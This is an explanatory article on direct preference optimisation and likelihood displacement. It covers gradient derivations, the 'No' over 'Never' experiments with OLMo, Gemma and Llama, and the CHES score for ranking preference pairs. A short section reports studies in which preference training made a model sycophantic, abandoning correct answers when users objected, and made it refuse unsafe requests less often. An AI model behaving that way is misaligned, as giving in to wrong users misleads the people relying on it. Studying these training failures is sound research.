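# Why preference training can make a language model worse, and how the similarity of chosen and rejected responses matters

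## How preference training works and why its goal leaves room for harm

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The better response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers use preference optimisation late in a model's development, once it can write fluently, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer. This often works, but it can also make the model less likely to produce the chosen responses, even while the training loss (the number that training drives down) keeps falling.

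The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Recent open models still go through a DPO stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used DPO between imitation training and reinforcement learning in *Olmo 3* (December 2025), and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a short DPO stage. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues used no reinforcement learning for the Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4* (October 2026), so DPO was those models' last training stage.

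### From single tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network reads the text so far and computes a vector from it, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, its token unembedding $W_z$. The inner product of the two vectors is the token's score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

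$$\pi(z \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\, h\rangle}}{\sum_{v} e^{\langle W_v,\, h\rangle}}$$

In the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, the vectors have 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 196,608 tokens. The scores of all these tokens depend on the same $h$, so a change to $h$ that lowers one token's score generally changes the others too. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others.

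The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers use the log-probability, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −20, or a chance of about two in a billion. Such a low probability is ordinary because there are so many ways to word an answer. Each drop of 1 in log-probability makes a response about 2.7 times less likely.

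Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses. Each step adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of the response. SFT needs good responses to imitate, but comparisons between responses are often easier to collect, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, because judging two answers takes less skill than writing a good one.

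The responses in a preference pair can be on-policy, meaning sampled from the model being trained. Liu and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt from their own SFT model, scored them with a second model, and kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected if the scores were far enough apart. Off-policy responses come from any other source, such as human writers, an old dataset or, for Olmo 3, other language models. The model may already give an off-policy response almost no probability, and lowering the probability of such an unlikely response has side effects of its own.

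### The DPO loss

DPO grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers first fit a reward model, which gives every response a score $r$, and then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from its starting point. To fit the reward model they commonly assume that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

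$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The reinforcement-learning step has an exact solution on paper. For any reward $r$, the best language model $\pi$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is an expression in probabilities that the language model itself supplies, and the separate reward model drops out. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and obtained the DPO loss:

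$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of that model from before preference training. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that value is close to 1.

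The quantity $\hat r(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The developer picks the constant $\beta$, which sets how much a given change counts. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the model has to move from the reference model before the loss flattens out. LLM-jp-4 was trained with $\beta = 0.5$.

### One number for two probabilities

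The margin $M$ is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's. Rearranging the DPO loss for a single pair gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reference model's margin $M_{\text{ref}}$ never changes during training, so the loss on a pair depends only on how much the trained model's margin has grown.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one at −22. Training begins at the reference model, so the margin has not grown yet and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.693. If training then takes the chosen response to −25 and the rejected one to −40, the rejected response has fallen much further, so the margin has grown by 13, from 2 to 15. The loss is now $-\log \sigma(1.3)$, or about 0.241. This is a clear improvement in the loss, which is all that training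 minimises, even though the chosen response has lost 5 units of log-probability and is $e^5$, or about 148, times less likely than before.

Quite different outcomes give exactly the same loss:

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Growth in margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall | −20 to −25 | −22 to −40 | 13 | 0.241 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −20 to −15 | −22 to −30 | 13 | 0.241 |
| Both rise | −20 to −6 | −22 to −21 | 13 | 0.241 |

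Nothing in the loss singles out the middle row, although most people would expect that result from a method that trains on "this one is better than that one". *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as one equation with two unknowns. In its example, the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one at 0.01, and the loss reaches its minimum when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, and any other pair in the same ratio, however small. (The example uses a softened version of the loss, because the standard one keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum.) *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) examines the limit that the standard loss approaches. Under some simplifying assumptions, a model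 reaches that limit if the rejected responses lose all their probability and each chosen response keeps some, however little. The remaining probability can go to any text that does not appear in the data as a rejected response, including nonsense.

The reference model contributes only the fixed number $M_{\text{ref}}$ to the loss for a pair, and this number is the same whether the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rise or fall. The reference model therefore doesn't directly keep the chosen response's probability from changing.

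The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, makes this harder to see. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell^+ - \nabla_\theta\, \ell^-\big]$$

with $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ for the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Training steps against the gradient, so the first term in the square brackets pushes the chosen response up and the second pushes the rejected response down. On its own, the upward push would do what one expects. But both pushes act on the same parameters. If the two responses resemble each other inside the network, pushing the rejected one down drags the chosen one along, sometimes by more than the upward push can make good. The factor in front of the brackets only sets the strength of the step: it is 0.5 at the start of the worked example and about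 0.21 at the end.

Real training runs show the same thing. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences. Between the first pass through the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6. Training normally uses far fewer passes (LLM-jp-4 had two), so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its usual size. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, found that on a dataset of summaries both log-probabilities tended to rise in one case and fall in another, while the margin grew in each. A rise in both can also be a failure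 if the purpose was to stop the model from giving the rejected response.

We should expect DPO to lower the probability of the chosen responses somewhat. Developers often run SFT on these responses first and use the result as the reference model. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that DPO must then lower their probability. If SFT has fit the chosen responses perfectly, the model already gives each one a probability that matches its frequency in the training data, so any later change must make them less likely on average. But SFT never fits them perfectly, and the experiments with "No" and "Never" show that the probability also falls in models that had no such SFT.

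### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Suppose that preference training has lowered the loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Likelihood displacement has occurred if the average log-probability of the chosen responses is lower after training than before:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)$$

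The term "displacement" also applies to a single pair whose chosen response has become less likely. For a dataset, it refers to the average change, so some chosen responses may become more likely even when the dataset as a whole shows displacement.

The probability that the chosen response loses goes to other responses. This displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Suppose the prompt is "Is 91 a prime number?" and the chosen response is "No, 91 is 7 times 13." If the model shifts towards "No, because 7 × 13 = 91", its answer is just as good. If it shifts towards "Yes, 91 is prime", training has made a wrong answer more likely, which is the opposite of what the pair was meant to do.

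The inequality does not distinguish these two cases because it covers only the chosen responses. Distinguishing them requires checking which responses gained probability, which is hard when responses are long because there are too many candidates to list. Razin and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to say which kinds of response will gain. Because ordinary training for helpfulness has often improved models, they infer that displacement may often be benign there, but they did not trace where the probability went in those models.

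### Three kinds of harm

Preference training can do three kinds of harm, none of which implies another. The easiest to detect is a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, which can be measured with the training pairs alone. The second is lost capability, where the model gets worse at tasks it could do before, such as mathematics or programming, which only tests of those tasks can detect. The third is changed behaviour, where the model starts to act in a way that nobody intended, for instance by complying with dangerous requests or giving in to users who are wrong. This can happen even if its test scores don't fall.

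In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model gives to chosen responses with the quality of its answers. They trained two Cohere models with DPO and two related methods, then had a reward model compare their answers with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models that gave the chosen responses higher probability did not consistently win more comparisons, and those with very large margins between the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses won fewer. Somewhat lower probabilities for the chosen responses tended to go with more varied answers and better results on new prompts, while higher ones went with better recall of facts. Quality here means one reward model's scores, but by that measure, a developer who ranked the models by the probability of the chosen responses would sometimes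 have picked a worse one.

A model can also get worse under SFT, which only makes the target responses more likely. Ettinger and colleagues found that their own model performed worse after further SFT on reasoning texts from Qwen3 32B, another developer's model.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model factual questions and then objected to its answers. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before the DPO stage and 32% after it. The test used only questions that the model had at first answered correctly both before and after DPO, so its behaviour had changed without a loss of knowledge. Plain SFT on the chosen responses also made the model give in more often, though the increase was less than half as large, so the change does not require those responses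 to become less likely.

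## Teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never" and getting "Yes"

Even when Razin and colleagues trained language models on preference datasets of one prompt and two one-word responses, the chosen word became less likely. In the most striking case, they trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

### One prompt, two tokens

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a collection of questions that probe a model's character. Each prompt contains a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asks whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues showed one example in a January 2025 talk, a statement that doing bad things is sometimes necessary to reach important goals. A developer who wants a safe model would want it to answer with some form of "no".

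Razin and colleagues first trained the models with one pass of SFT on all 1,000 prompts. If a statement endorsed the idea that the ends justify the means, the target answer was chosen at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Otherwise, it was chosen at random from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely". They then trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$. They did ten runs for each pair of tokens, using a different prompt each time. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

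The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in a run, averaged over the runs. "Other spellings" are tokens for the same word with a leading space or different capitalization, which the model treats as separate vocabulary items.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
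| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no" | "Yes" in several spellings |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" | None |
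| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the training preferred "Yes" over "No", the displacement was benign. Llama-3-8B almost completely stopped answering "Yes", but it answered "yes" instead. In all the catastrophic cases, the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

Many of these falls start from a peak that training had created. OLMo-1B's "Yes" first gained 0.87 in five steps, then lost most of it and ended 0.18 above its starting point. Gemma-2B's "No" and Llama-3-8B's "Sure" also ended far above where they began. Likelihood displacement is defined by comparing a model before and after training, so these three cases don't count as displacement.

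The turn to "Yes" was temporary too. After five steps of training OLMo-1B on "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40 in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept. By step 25 the probability had shifted to " no" with a leading space, and by step 100 " no" and " No" had gained a combined 0.84. So the model ended up giving the right answer in an unusual spelling. This is somewhat reassuring, but ordinary preference training visits each pair only a few times, so the first few steps are arguably the more realistic part of the experiment. In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the three biggest gainers in no more than three of the ten runs, so most of the evidence for the headline result comes from OLMo-1B.

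The result held up when Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO, a loss that pulls the growth of the margin towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever more growth. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and after 25 steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 in all ten runs. By step 100 nearly all the probability was on " no" again. The other two models changed much less under IPO.

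### Which explanations it rules out

Earlier papers had attributed the fall in the chosen response's probability to a model having too little capacity to fit all its training pairs at once, to interference between many pairs, or to overlap between long responses that share many tokens. None of these can explain the fall here, because an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a single pair of one-token responses.

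The remaining possible cause is the SFT stage, which *From r to Q* had blamed. Razin and colleagues therefore ran DPO on the three models without any SFT, and the chosen token's probability again fell at some point in training for all six combinations of model and token pair. Some falls were small, such as from 0.98 to 0.85 for OLMo-1B's "No". Others were nearly total, such as for Llama-3-8B's "Sure", which dropped from 0.99 to almost zero as the probability moved to " certain", before recovering by step 100.

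The preferred response's probability can therefore fall without SFT, though SFT may affect where that probability goes. Without SFT, OLMo-1B no longer shifted probability to "Yes" when trained to prefer "No" over "Never", while Gemma-2B did so more often than with SFT. After five steps, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in seven of ten Gemma-2B runs. Capacity, dataset size and overlap may still matter in larger training runs, but the fall can happen without them, so some cause must already be present with one prompt and two tokens.

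### Deriving the change for one token

With one-token responses, the mathematics is short enough to do in full. Let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ their unembeddings. Let $\bar W = \sum_v p_v W_v$ be the average of all the unembeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, for any token $z$,

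$$\ln p_z = \langle W_z, h\rangle - \ln \sum_v e^{\langle W_v, h\rangle}$$

Razin and colleagues make one simplifying assumption, which is that training can adjust the hidden embedding $h$ directly, as if it were a parameter like the unembeddings. The gradient of $\ln p_z$ then has two parts:

$$\nabla_h \ln p_z = W_z - \bar W, \qquad \nabla_{W_v} \ln p_z = (\mathbb{1}[v = z] - p_v)\,h$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=z]$ is 1 if $v$ and $z$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. A DPO step moves the parameters along the chosen token's gradient minus the rejected token's gradient. Everything the two gradients have in common cancels in this subtraction, and what remains is simple:

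- $h$ moves in the direction $W_+ - W_-$.
- $W_+$ moves in the direction $h$, and $W_-$ moves in the direction $-h$.
- All other unembeddings stay where they are.

To find how fast the chosen token's log-probability changes, take the inner product of its own gradient with this movement. Leaving out a positive factor that only sets the speed, the rate is

$$\underbrace{\|h\|^2\,(1 - p_+ + p_-)}_{\text{from training } W} \;+\; \underbrace{\langle W_+ - \bar W,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle}_{\text{from training } h}$$

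The first term is never negative, because $p_+$ is at most 1, so training the unembeddings never lowers the chosen token's probability. The second term can have either sign. When $h$ moves, every token's score changes, and the chosen token loses probability if its score rises by less than the weighted average rise across all tokens. If the second term is negative and larger in size than the first, the chosen token's probability falls, even though each step widens its lead over the rejected token.

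### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose that a model knows only "No", "Never" and "Yes", and that its vectors have two entries:

$$W_{\text{No}} = (2, 0), \quad W_{\text{Never}} = (4, 2), \quad W_{\text{Yes}} = (-4, 0), \quad h = (0.1155, -1.01)$$

The scores are about 0.23, −1.56 and −0.46, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first entry is a crude measure of negation, with "Never" as a stronger "No" and "Yes" on the opposite side.

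Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} = (-2, -2)$. The average unembedding is $\bar W = (0.4, 0.2)$. For "No", the first term is $1.033 \times (1 - 0.6 + 0.1)$, or about 0.52, and the second is $(1.6, -0.2)\cdot(-2,-2) = -2.8$. The sum is about −2.3, so the probability of "No" falls even though it is the chosen token.

The same calculation works for the other two tokens, except that the bracket in the first term becomes $(-1 - p_+ + p_-)$ for the rejected token and $(-p_+ + p_-)$ for any third token.

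| Token | From training $W$ | From training $h$ | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | +0.52 | −2.80 | −2.3 |
| Never (rejected) | −1.55 | −10.80 | −12.4 |
| Yes | −0.52 | +9.20 | +8.7 |

The probability of "No" falls, but that of "Never" falls much faster, so the margin grows and the loss decreases. All the probability they lose goes to "Yes", the only other token.

One large step, moving $h$, $W_{\text{No}}$ and $W_{\text{Never}}$ by 0.1 times the directions above, lowers the probability of "No" from 0.60 to 0.40 and of "Never" from 0.10 to 0.02, while raising that of "Yes" from 0.30 to 0.58. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss improves from 0.693 to 0.642, even though the model now gives the opposite answer more often than not.

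### Why the probability goes to "Yes"

Third tokens keep their unembeddings, so their scores $\langle W_z, h\rangle$ change only because $h$ moves along $W_+ - W_-$. The score of a third token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle W_z, W_+ - W_-\rangle$. Everything else that affects how fast its log-probability changes is the same for all third tokens, so the one whose log-probability grows fastest is the one whose unembedding has the largest inner product with $W_+ - W_-$. How much probability it gains also depends on how much it had, because a rare token's probability can double several times and still be small.

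This direction can have little to do with the chosen token's meaning. Researchers have often found that the directions of unembeddings encode meaning, so "No" and "Never" presumably share a component that represents negation. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels the part of that component they have in common. If "Never" has a larger negation component than "No", as in the example, the difference points away from negation, and training makes "Yes" more likely.

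When the model is trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the subtraction has the opposite effect. The two tokens differ mainly in whether they agree, so the difference points towards agreement, and " yes" becomes more likely along with every other way of agreeing. This fits the benign rows of the table.

Razin and colleagues checked part of this account by splitting $W_+ - W_-$ into a component along $W_+$ and a component orthogonal to it. The orthogonal component was longer for all six pairs in the table. For "No" over "Never", the parallel and orthogonal lengths were 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, and 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B. So $h$ mostly moves in directions unrelated to the chosen token, which means an unrelated or opposite token can gain probability. But these lengths don't predict how bad the outcome is. Gemma-2B's difference vector is almost entirely orthogonal to "No", yet the probability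 of "No" fell far less than it did in OLMo-1B.

The second term can also be split up by token, which shows more exactly what a fall requires:

$$\langle W_+ - \bar W,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle = p_-\|W_+ - W_-\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq +,-} p_z\,\langle W_+ - W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

The rejected token's contribution is never negative, so in a vocabulary of two words the chosen token's probability could only rise. For it to fall, a third token must gain more from the movement of $h$ than the chosen token does, and must already have enough probability to matter. In the example, "Never" contributes +0.8 and "Yes" contributes −3.6, for the total of −2.8 found earlier.

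The weight $p_z$ may explain why SFT changed OLMo-1B's behaviour. SFT had taught the model to answer prompts of this kind with one of nine words, several of them forms of "yes", so "Yes" may have been more probable at the start of DPO than in the model without SFT. Razin and colleagues did not test this.

The paper's version of the theorem groups the terms differently, to isolate the inner product $\langle W_+, W_-\rangle$. The larger this is, with the rest held fixed, the faster the chosen token's probability falls, which the paper interprets as formalizing the intuition that similar responses cause displacement. That intuition fails if the two unembeddings are identical, because $W_+ - W_-$ is then zero and $h$ does not move. The risky pairs are similar enough to cancel most of the push in the chosen token's favour, but different enough to move $h$.

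### When the hidden embedding cannot move

Yuan and colleagues proved a seemingly opposite result. Their theorem also covers one-token responses, but in it DPO always raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one. The difference is that they freeze the hidden embeddings and train only the last layer, which holds the unembeddings.

They also assume that the model starts with its probability spread evenly over $K$ tokens, including the chosen and the rejected one. The gradients of the two log-probabilities then have an inner product of $-\|h\|^2/K$, and each has a squared length of $\|h\|^2(K-1)/K$. In a DPO step, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to the squared length of its own gradient minus the inner product, which is $\|h\|^2$. The two-term formula gives the same answer, because its second term disappears when $h$ is frozen and its first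 term is $\|h\|^2$ when $p_+ = p_- = 1/K$.

So the two results agree. Razin and colleagues prove the frozen case as well and don't need the even spread, because $1 - p_+ + p_-$ cannot be negative whatever the probabilities are. The three-word example behaves as both theorems require:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| One step, training $W$ only | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
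| One step, training $W$ and $h$ | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

The failure in the example comes entirely from changes to $h$. Preference training normally updates the layers that compute $h$, so the case where $h$ is frozen is mainly useful for locating the cause.

A movable $h$ doesn't guarantee that the chosen log-probability falls either, since the second term can be positive. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the chosen response. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen log-probability rose. Much like "Yes" and "No", these two words differ in exactly what the model is being trained to distinguish.

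*ECHO* (2026) examines a more severe failure, in which preference training continues until the model's output collapses to a narrow vocabulary. It also traces the failure to the last hidden embedding, where an offset builds up. It argues that earlier studies of displacement, including those by Razin and by Yuan and their colleagues, described the symptoms in terms of probabilities. This description understates the one-token derivation, which already relies on the movement of $h$.

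### From free vectors to a real network

The weakest point of the derivation is the assumption that training can move $h$ freely. In a real network, $h$ is the output of many layers, and training changes it only by changing their parameters. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to those parameters, a small gradient step moves $h$ along $JJ^\top(W_+ - W_-)$ instead of $W_+ - W_-$. The derivation treats $JJ^\top$ as the identity, but it stretches the movement in some directions and shrinks it in others, so the token that gains most may not be the one the simple formula predicts. The theorems also describe plain gradient descent with very small steps, while the experiments used RMSProp, which distorts the movement further by rescaling the step for each parameter separately.

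The formula also gives only the rate of change at one moment. We can use it to explain why "Yes" might surge in the first few steps, but not to predict that " no" will have replaced it by step 25, because $h$, the unembeddings and all the probabilities will have changed by then. Predicting a whole run would require tracking all of these as they change.

Real datasets also contain more than one prompt, and other pairs can add to the damage. Razin and colleagues extended the one-token analysis to this case. A pair with chosen token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$ for another prompt $\tilde x$ changes the log-probability of $y^+$ for prompt $x$ in proportion to

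$$\big(\mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + p(\tilde y^- \mid x) - p(\tilde y^+ \mid x)\big)\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$$

In the Persona data, the inner product of the hidden embeddings was positive for every two prompts checked, in all three models, so the sign of the other pair's effect depends on the bracket. The bracket is negative if the other pair rejects the token that this one chooses, but it can also be negative when the two pairs have no token in common. Suppose one pair teaches the model to answer "No" to its prompt, and another teaches it to prefer "Sure" over "Maybe" for a different prompt. If the model finds "Sure" more likely than "Maybe" on the first prompt, training on the second pair lowers the probability of "No" there. Displacement can happen without a large dataset, but a large dataset can make it worse.

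Razin and colleagues ran their one-token experiments on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and used answers that no one would train a chatbot to give as whole responses. They report a similar shift on full-length answers, where training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it refuse less often, but they don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. For responses of more than one token, the formula includes the hidden embeddings at every position. Razin and colleagues used the inner products between these embeddings to derive the CHES score, which ranks pairs by how much displacement to expect.

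## Ranking real preference pairs by how alike the model represents them

Real responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so Razin and colleagues extended their one-token theorem to responses of any length. They used the result to derive a score that developers can compute before training for each of the thousands of pairs in a preference dataset. They then tested whether training on high-scoring pairs makes the chosen responses less likely.

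### What changes when responses get longer

To predict a response of $n$ tokens, the model computes $n$ hidden embeddings, one for each token. Let $h^+_k$ be the embedding from which it predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^-_l$ the one from which it predicts the $l$-th token of the rejected response. The two responses share their first embedding, because at that point the model has read only the prompt. The later embeddings also depend on the response so far.

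Suppose again that training can move every hidden embedding freely, that the dataset contains a single pair, and that its two responses start with different tokens. (If they share an opening, a similar analysis starts at the first token that differs.) Leaving out a positive factor that only sets the speed, the chosen response's log-probability changes at the rate

$$F \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{n_+}\sum_{l=1}^{n_+} a_{kl}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_l\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{n_+}\sum_{l=1}^{n_-} b_{kl}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_l\rangle$$

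where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and the coefficients $a_{kl}$ and $b_{kl}$ lie between −2 and 2. The choice of loss affects only the speed factor, so the result holds for IPO as well as DPO.

$F$ is the effect of moving the hidden embeddings. It contains the first-token term from the "No" and "Never" analysis, which can be negative, and a sum of squares for the later tokens. The later tokens can't lower $F$ because each embedding belongs to only one response after the two responses diverge, so making the rejected response less likely can't move the chosen response's embeddings.

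The two double sums are the effect of training the token unembeddings. With one-token responses, this never made the chosen token less likely, because both tokens followed the same text and the upward push was always larger than the downward one. With longer responses it can, because the model uses the same unembedding for a token such as "the" wherever it scores that token as a possible next token. Changing the unembeddings to make the rejected response less likely therefore also changes the scores at every position in the chosen response, and the effect is stronger where the hidden embeddings are more alike. If the coefficients are positive, similarity between the two responses makes the chosen response less likely, while similarity among the chosen response's own embeddings makes it more likely.

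### The coefficients

Each coefficient compares two prediction errors. Let $p^+_k$ be the list of probabilities that the model gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary at position $k$ of the chosen response, and let $e^+_k$ be a list with a 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others. With $p^-_l$ and $e^-_l$ defined in the same way for the rejected response,

$$b_{kl} = \langle e^+_k - p^+_k,\; e^-_l - p^-_l\rangle$$

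and $a_{kl}$ is the same expression with both positions in the chosen response. If the model was almost certain of the right token at either position, the error there is close to zero and so is the coefficient. Most of the interaction therefore comes from tokens that the model did not expect.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at both positions. If the two hidden embeddings have a positive inner product, pushing down the rejected token affects the chosen one as follows:

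| Chosen token | Rejected token | $b_{kl}$ | Effect on the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | +1.46 | Falls, because training lowers the same token |
| B | C | +0.46 | Falls, because A gains most when C is lowered |
| A | C | −0.24 | Rises, because A gains most when C is lowered |

The middle row shows that two responses can interfere even when they share no words. Lowering the probability of C mainly raises the probability of A, which was already the most likely token, and A competes with B in the chosen response.

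*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examines a similar interaction by taking a single training step and measuring how the probabilities of other answers change. The step raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and had a negligible effect on an unrelated answer to the same prompt. The paper calls the effect on related answers "semantic spillover" and suggests it may cause likelihood displacement.

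### The CHES score

For two responses of 300 tokens each, the formula has 180,000 coefficients. Razin and colleagues simplified it by setting all of them to one. They justify this by reporting that, across three models and two datasets, just over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. The simplification still treats the rest, almost a third, as positive, and it ignores how much the positive ones differ in size.

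With every coefficient equal to one, the double sums collapse, because adding up the inner products of many vectors gives the same result as adding up the vectors first. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the chosen response's hidden embeddings and $H^-$ the sum of the rejected response's. Dropping $F$ and reversing the sign, so that a high value means a downward push, gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

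$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

Ranking the pairs takes one pass of the data through the model and no training. The same pair can rank high for one model and low for another.

For a small example, let the chosen response's embeddings add up to $(3,1)$, which has a squared length of 10.

| Sum for the rejected response | Inner product with $(3,1)$ | CHES score |
|---|---|---|
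| $(4,2)$ | 14 | +4 |
| $(1,3)$ | 6 | −4 |
| $(2,6)$ | 12 | +2 |

The score is positive when the rejected sum extends further in the direction of the chosen sum than the chosen sum itself does. The vector $(4,2)$ points in almost the same direction as $(3,1)$ and is longer, so the score is positive and predicts displacement from that pair. The vector $(1,3)$ extends less far in the direction of $(3,1)$, so its score is negative.

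"Similarity" is a loose name for this quantity. A rejected response identical to the chosen one would score 0, which is lower than the +4 for $(4,2)$. The lower score is appropriate because the upward and downward pushes on identical responses cancel out. The score also depends on which response is the chosen one, so swapping the roles of $(3,1)$ and $(4,2)$ changes it from +4 to −6.

Every pair of one-token responses scores exactly 0, because both tokens follow the same prompt and so have the same hidden embedding. "No" over "Never" therefore gets the same score as "Yes" over "No", although training on the first pair did far more damage in OLMo-1B. Those pairs differ in $F$, which the score leaves out. CHES covers an additional cause of displacement that appears in longer responses, and it doesn't replace the one-token analysis.

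### Long rejected responses score high

In the table, $(2,6)$ points in the same direction as $(1,3)$ but is twice as long, which alone raises the score from −4 to +2. A longer response can have this effect because it adds more vectors to the sum, and in current models these vectors rarely cancel out. Razin and colleagues found that for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the embeddings of different responses were positive.

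As a crude approximation, suppose that all the inner products equal the same positive number $c$. The score is then

$$\text{CHES} \approx c\,n_+\,(n_- - n_+)$$

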